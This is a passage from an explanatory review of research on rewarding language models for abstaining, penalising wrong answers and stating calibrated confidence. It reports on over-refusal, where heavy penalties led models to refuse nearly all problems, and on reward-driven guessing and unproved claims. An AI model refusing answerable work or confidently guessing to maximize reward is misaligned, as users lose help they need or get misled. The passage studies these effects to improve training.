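Accuracy appears to fall most on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so a drop of 8 points is about three problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points there even though it hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems, so much of the loss may be noise. Losses on larger tests were mostly between 0 and 5 points.

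It is much less clear whether the remedy causes needless refusals of factual questions. The SelfAware questions in this experiment were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. Its accuracy on mathematics shows that it didn't refuse everything, but Song and colleagues gave it no answerable factual questions. They conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the models could equally have learned to refuse anything that doesn't look like a solvable mathematics problem, especially when the prompt suggests refusing.

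The reward also trains the model to admit ignorance only in some cases. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, such as the year an obscure album came out, "I don't know" still earns 0 and a wrong guess still isn't penalized.

The incentive changes if the model can't tell which problems have answers. Suppose 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model has a chance p of solving an answerable one. Refusing earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9p, so refusing earns more when p is below about 11%. If half the problems are unanswerable, answering never earns more than refusing. This may be why larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

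Some of the damage could also come from mistakes in the new problems. In a manual check, two of the researchers judged only about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be properly unanswerable. The other 13% or so would make up little more than 1% of the training set when rewrites are 10% of it, but more than 6% when they are 50%.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation in AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that a model should not answer definitively. The latter include questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

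Their main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. Asking for the dog's weight counts as abstaining, as does pointing out a false premise. The researchers report that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered recall by 24% on average. That figure comes from two models, both trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The results for reinforcement learning come from Tülu 3, which has a checkpoint from just before its RLVR stage.

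| Training | Model | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Abstention recall, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Tülu 3 8B | 74, 75 | 53, 51 |
| RLVR | Tülu 3 70B | 79, 79 | 67, 66 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78, 81 | 66, 46 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | s1.1 32B | 75, 80 | 71, 43 |

Preference training raised Tülu 3's score by ten points at both sizes, and the RLVR stage then lowered it by one or two. Kirichenko and colleagues call this drop a surprising degradation, but it is small, especially since the language model that graded the answers agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The two fine-tuned models lost 20 and 28 points. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning but whose full training is undisclosed, scored 66%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

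These results are evidence against the reward being the main reason reasoning models refuse less, because supervised fine-tuning has no reward for a right answer and yet came with by far the largest losses. A simpler explanation for the distilled model is that nearly all the traces it learned from reached a definite answer, since DeepSeek kept only reasoning samples with correct answers. Judging answers only by whether they are correct would then affect student models through the choice of training data.

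The test may exaggerate the losses, however. The researchers cut off the two fine-tuned models' reasoning after 4,000 tokens and added the words "Final Answer" to make them respond. This wording encourages a definite answer, and the researchers did not add it for the ordinary chat models.

Tülu 3 lost far less from reinforcement learning than the models that Song, Shi and Zhao trained. One likely reason is that the three researchers' prompt invited "I don't know" on every training problem, which produced refusals that the reward then discouraged. Tülu 3's training covered instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics.

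Doubt often appeared in the reasoning traces but not in the final answers. When the grader could also read the traces, it counted more abstentions, including on questions that did have answers. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy but not its abstention, and its recall on unanswerable word problems got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, part of the problem lies in how models answer, which changing the reward or even the prompt could affect. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when not to answer raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models.

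### A penalty large enough to stop all answers

Penalising wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, but a large penalty can make a model refuse everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used a model's accuracy before training to predict where this would happen. Most of the paper's experiments involve a different choice, between a verdict that is rewarded without any check and one that is rewarded only with a valid proof or counterexample. The same comparison applies to "I don't know", because its reward is fixed, while the reward for answering depends on whether the answer is right.

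They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Answering and refusing then have the same expected reward when

λ = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34

They expected the model to keep answering below this penalty and to mostly refuse above it. The rule is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input.

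| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays (%) | Refusals after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 37 | 1 and 3 |
| 1.88 | 65 | 3 |
| 2.93 | 75 | 6 |
| 9.38 (two runs) | 90 | 99 or more in both |

The model had refused 2% of the problems before training. At a penalty of 2.93 it kept answering, which contradicts the simple rule because the penalty was above 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training improves the model's mathematics while also discouraging it from answering when it isn't yet accurate enough to benefit, so the outcome depends on which effect is faster. In this run, accuracy on attempted training problems passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering often enough to benefit. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, below the required 90%, and the model stopped answering.

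Some of the rise in accuracy could have come from the model refusing hard problems, but not all of it. Accuracy also rose from about 71% to 79% in a run with the smallest penalty, where the model refused almost nothing.

Ideally, a model would refuse only the problems it is too unlikely to get right, but this model mostly didn't do that. At the highest penalty, it refused even problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At penalties below 2.34, it kept answering most of the problems on which refusing would have earned a higher reward. It was somewhat selective at a penalty of 2.93, where it refused 11% of the problems it had previously solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the others.

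The experiment leaves a wide gap between 2.93 and 9.38, so refusals could take over at any penalty in that range. It also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it, as the usual version does, can move the threshold.

Because of the race, it may help to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model's accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where the easy option was to make a claim without proving it. A model that first trained with a more generous reward for valid proofs later gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant problems. Without this first phase, the rate fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on problems where the model could answer "I don't know".

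### Separate scores for refusals and errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest comparison of rewards on factual questions. They trained two chat models with GRPO on questions from the CRAG test. One version of the reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other differed only in giving 0 for a refusal. The table shows average results on four tests when the models answered without retrieved documents. The refusal rates are calculated from the other two columns.

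| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: right | wrong | refused | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: right | wrong | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With the two-way reward, refusals almost disappeared and both models gave more right and more wrong answers. o3 similarly tends to make more claims than o1, but the cause is much clearer here because changing only the score for a refusal cut the error rate by 58 points in Qwen and 43 in Llama.

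The three-way reward also made the models better at choosing which questions to answer. Qwen was right on about 27% of the questions it attempted before training and 59% afterwards. For Llama, the share rose from 38% to 60%. KnowRL's model had barely improved by this measure. However, the three-way reward left both models with fewer right answers overall. Compared with no training, the share of right answers was about 4 points lower for Qwen and 1 point lower for Llama. Compared with the two-way reward, it was 10 points lower for Qwen and 6 points lower for Llama.

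After training with the three-way reward, Qwen still answered about a third of the CRAG questions and got 74% of those right. By Bottman and Oblomkov's simple comparison, it should have stopped answering altogether, because it was right on only 39% of the questions it attempted before training and the reward makes answering worthwhile only above 50%. Perhaps factual questions are easier to sort into answerable and unanswerable than mathematics problems, because a model has stored some facts well and others not at all, which an average doesn't show. Qwen was also larger than the model in the GSM8K experiment, and the penalty was milder than the one that caused total refusal there.

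Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing. These results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents, and the share of right answers is again calculated.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 refusals per 100 questions and removed only 1.1 right answers. Raising it again to 0.5 added 9.7 refusals and removed 6.1 right answers, so most of the new refusals replaced answers that would have been right. These figures suggest that the model had about a 63% chance of being right on the questions it newly refused, which is below the 75% needed for answering to earn more than refusing.

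The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for refusing gives the best balance. They measured balance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also scores a refusal as 0. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a false answer does, which researchers can't determine from a training experiment.

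A more elaborate method slightly lowered the average score when used with the three-way reward. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was right, and rewarded refusals on those questions. They suggest that the score fell because the labels went out of date as the model learned.

The training doesn't seem to have caused needless refusals in mathematics. On GSM8K, the trained Llama model refused 2.7% of the problems and answered 84.6% correctly, up from 83.0% before training. But all of this training used factual questions. The results show that an outcome-only reward teaches models to guess at facts when they train on facts, but not how much of that habit comes from training on mathematics.

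### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a *Brier score* to the usual reward for a right answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With equal weight on both parts, the reward is

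R = c − (q − c)²

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and its reward is correctness minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If it states 90% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81) = −0.27. If it states 30%, its expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.09. An outcome-only reward averages 0.3 in both cases, so it does not favor stating the accurate 30%.

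The model always maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p as its confidence, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model still gains by finding better answers. It never gains by refusing, since p² is at least 0. This reward accepts a poor guess if the stated confidence is accurate, whereas a three-way reward discourages it.

With the fixed penalty of a three-way reward, a developer has to choose one threshold for everyone. If the model states its confidence instead, a medical application could hide answers below 95% while a quiz application shows them all. But the false answers remain in the output, and a test such as SimpleQA would still count a wrong name labelled "10% confident" as an error if the grader ignored the label. Kalai and colleagues also point out that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, and they prefer to test whether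 a model answers or refuses appropriately at each stated threshold.

Yu and colleagues' survey treats good calibration and good decisions about whether to answer as separate targets, because a system can register its uncertainty and still give an answer it should have checked or withheld. An application that uses stated confidence therefore needs a rule for acting on it.

The reward can work only if the model has some usable information about whether its answers are right. Bottman and Oblomkov found that this information can survive training even when the model's answers no longer reflect it. In ten models that had collapsed into making unproved claims about logic problems, a probe trained on the hidden states before reinforcement learning still ranked a random true claim above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time. However, those problems supplied everything needed to work out the answer.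 A model asked for a date it never stored cannot work it out, and could at best detect that the date is missing.
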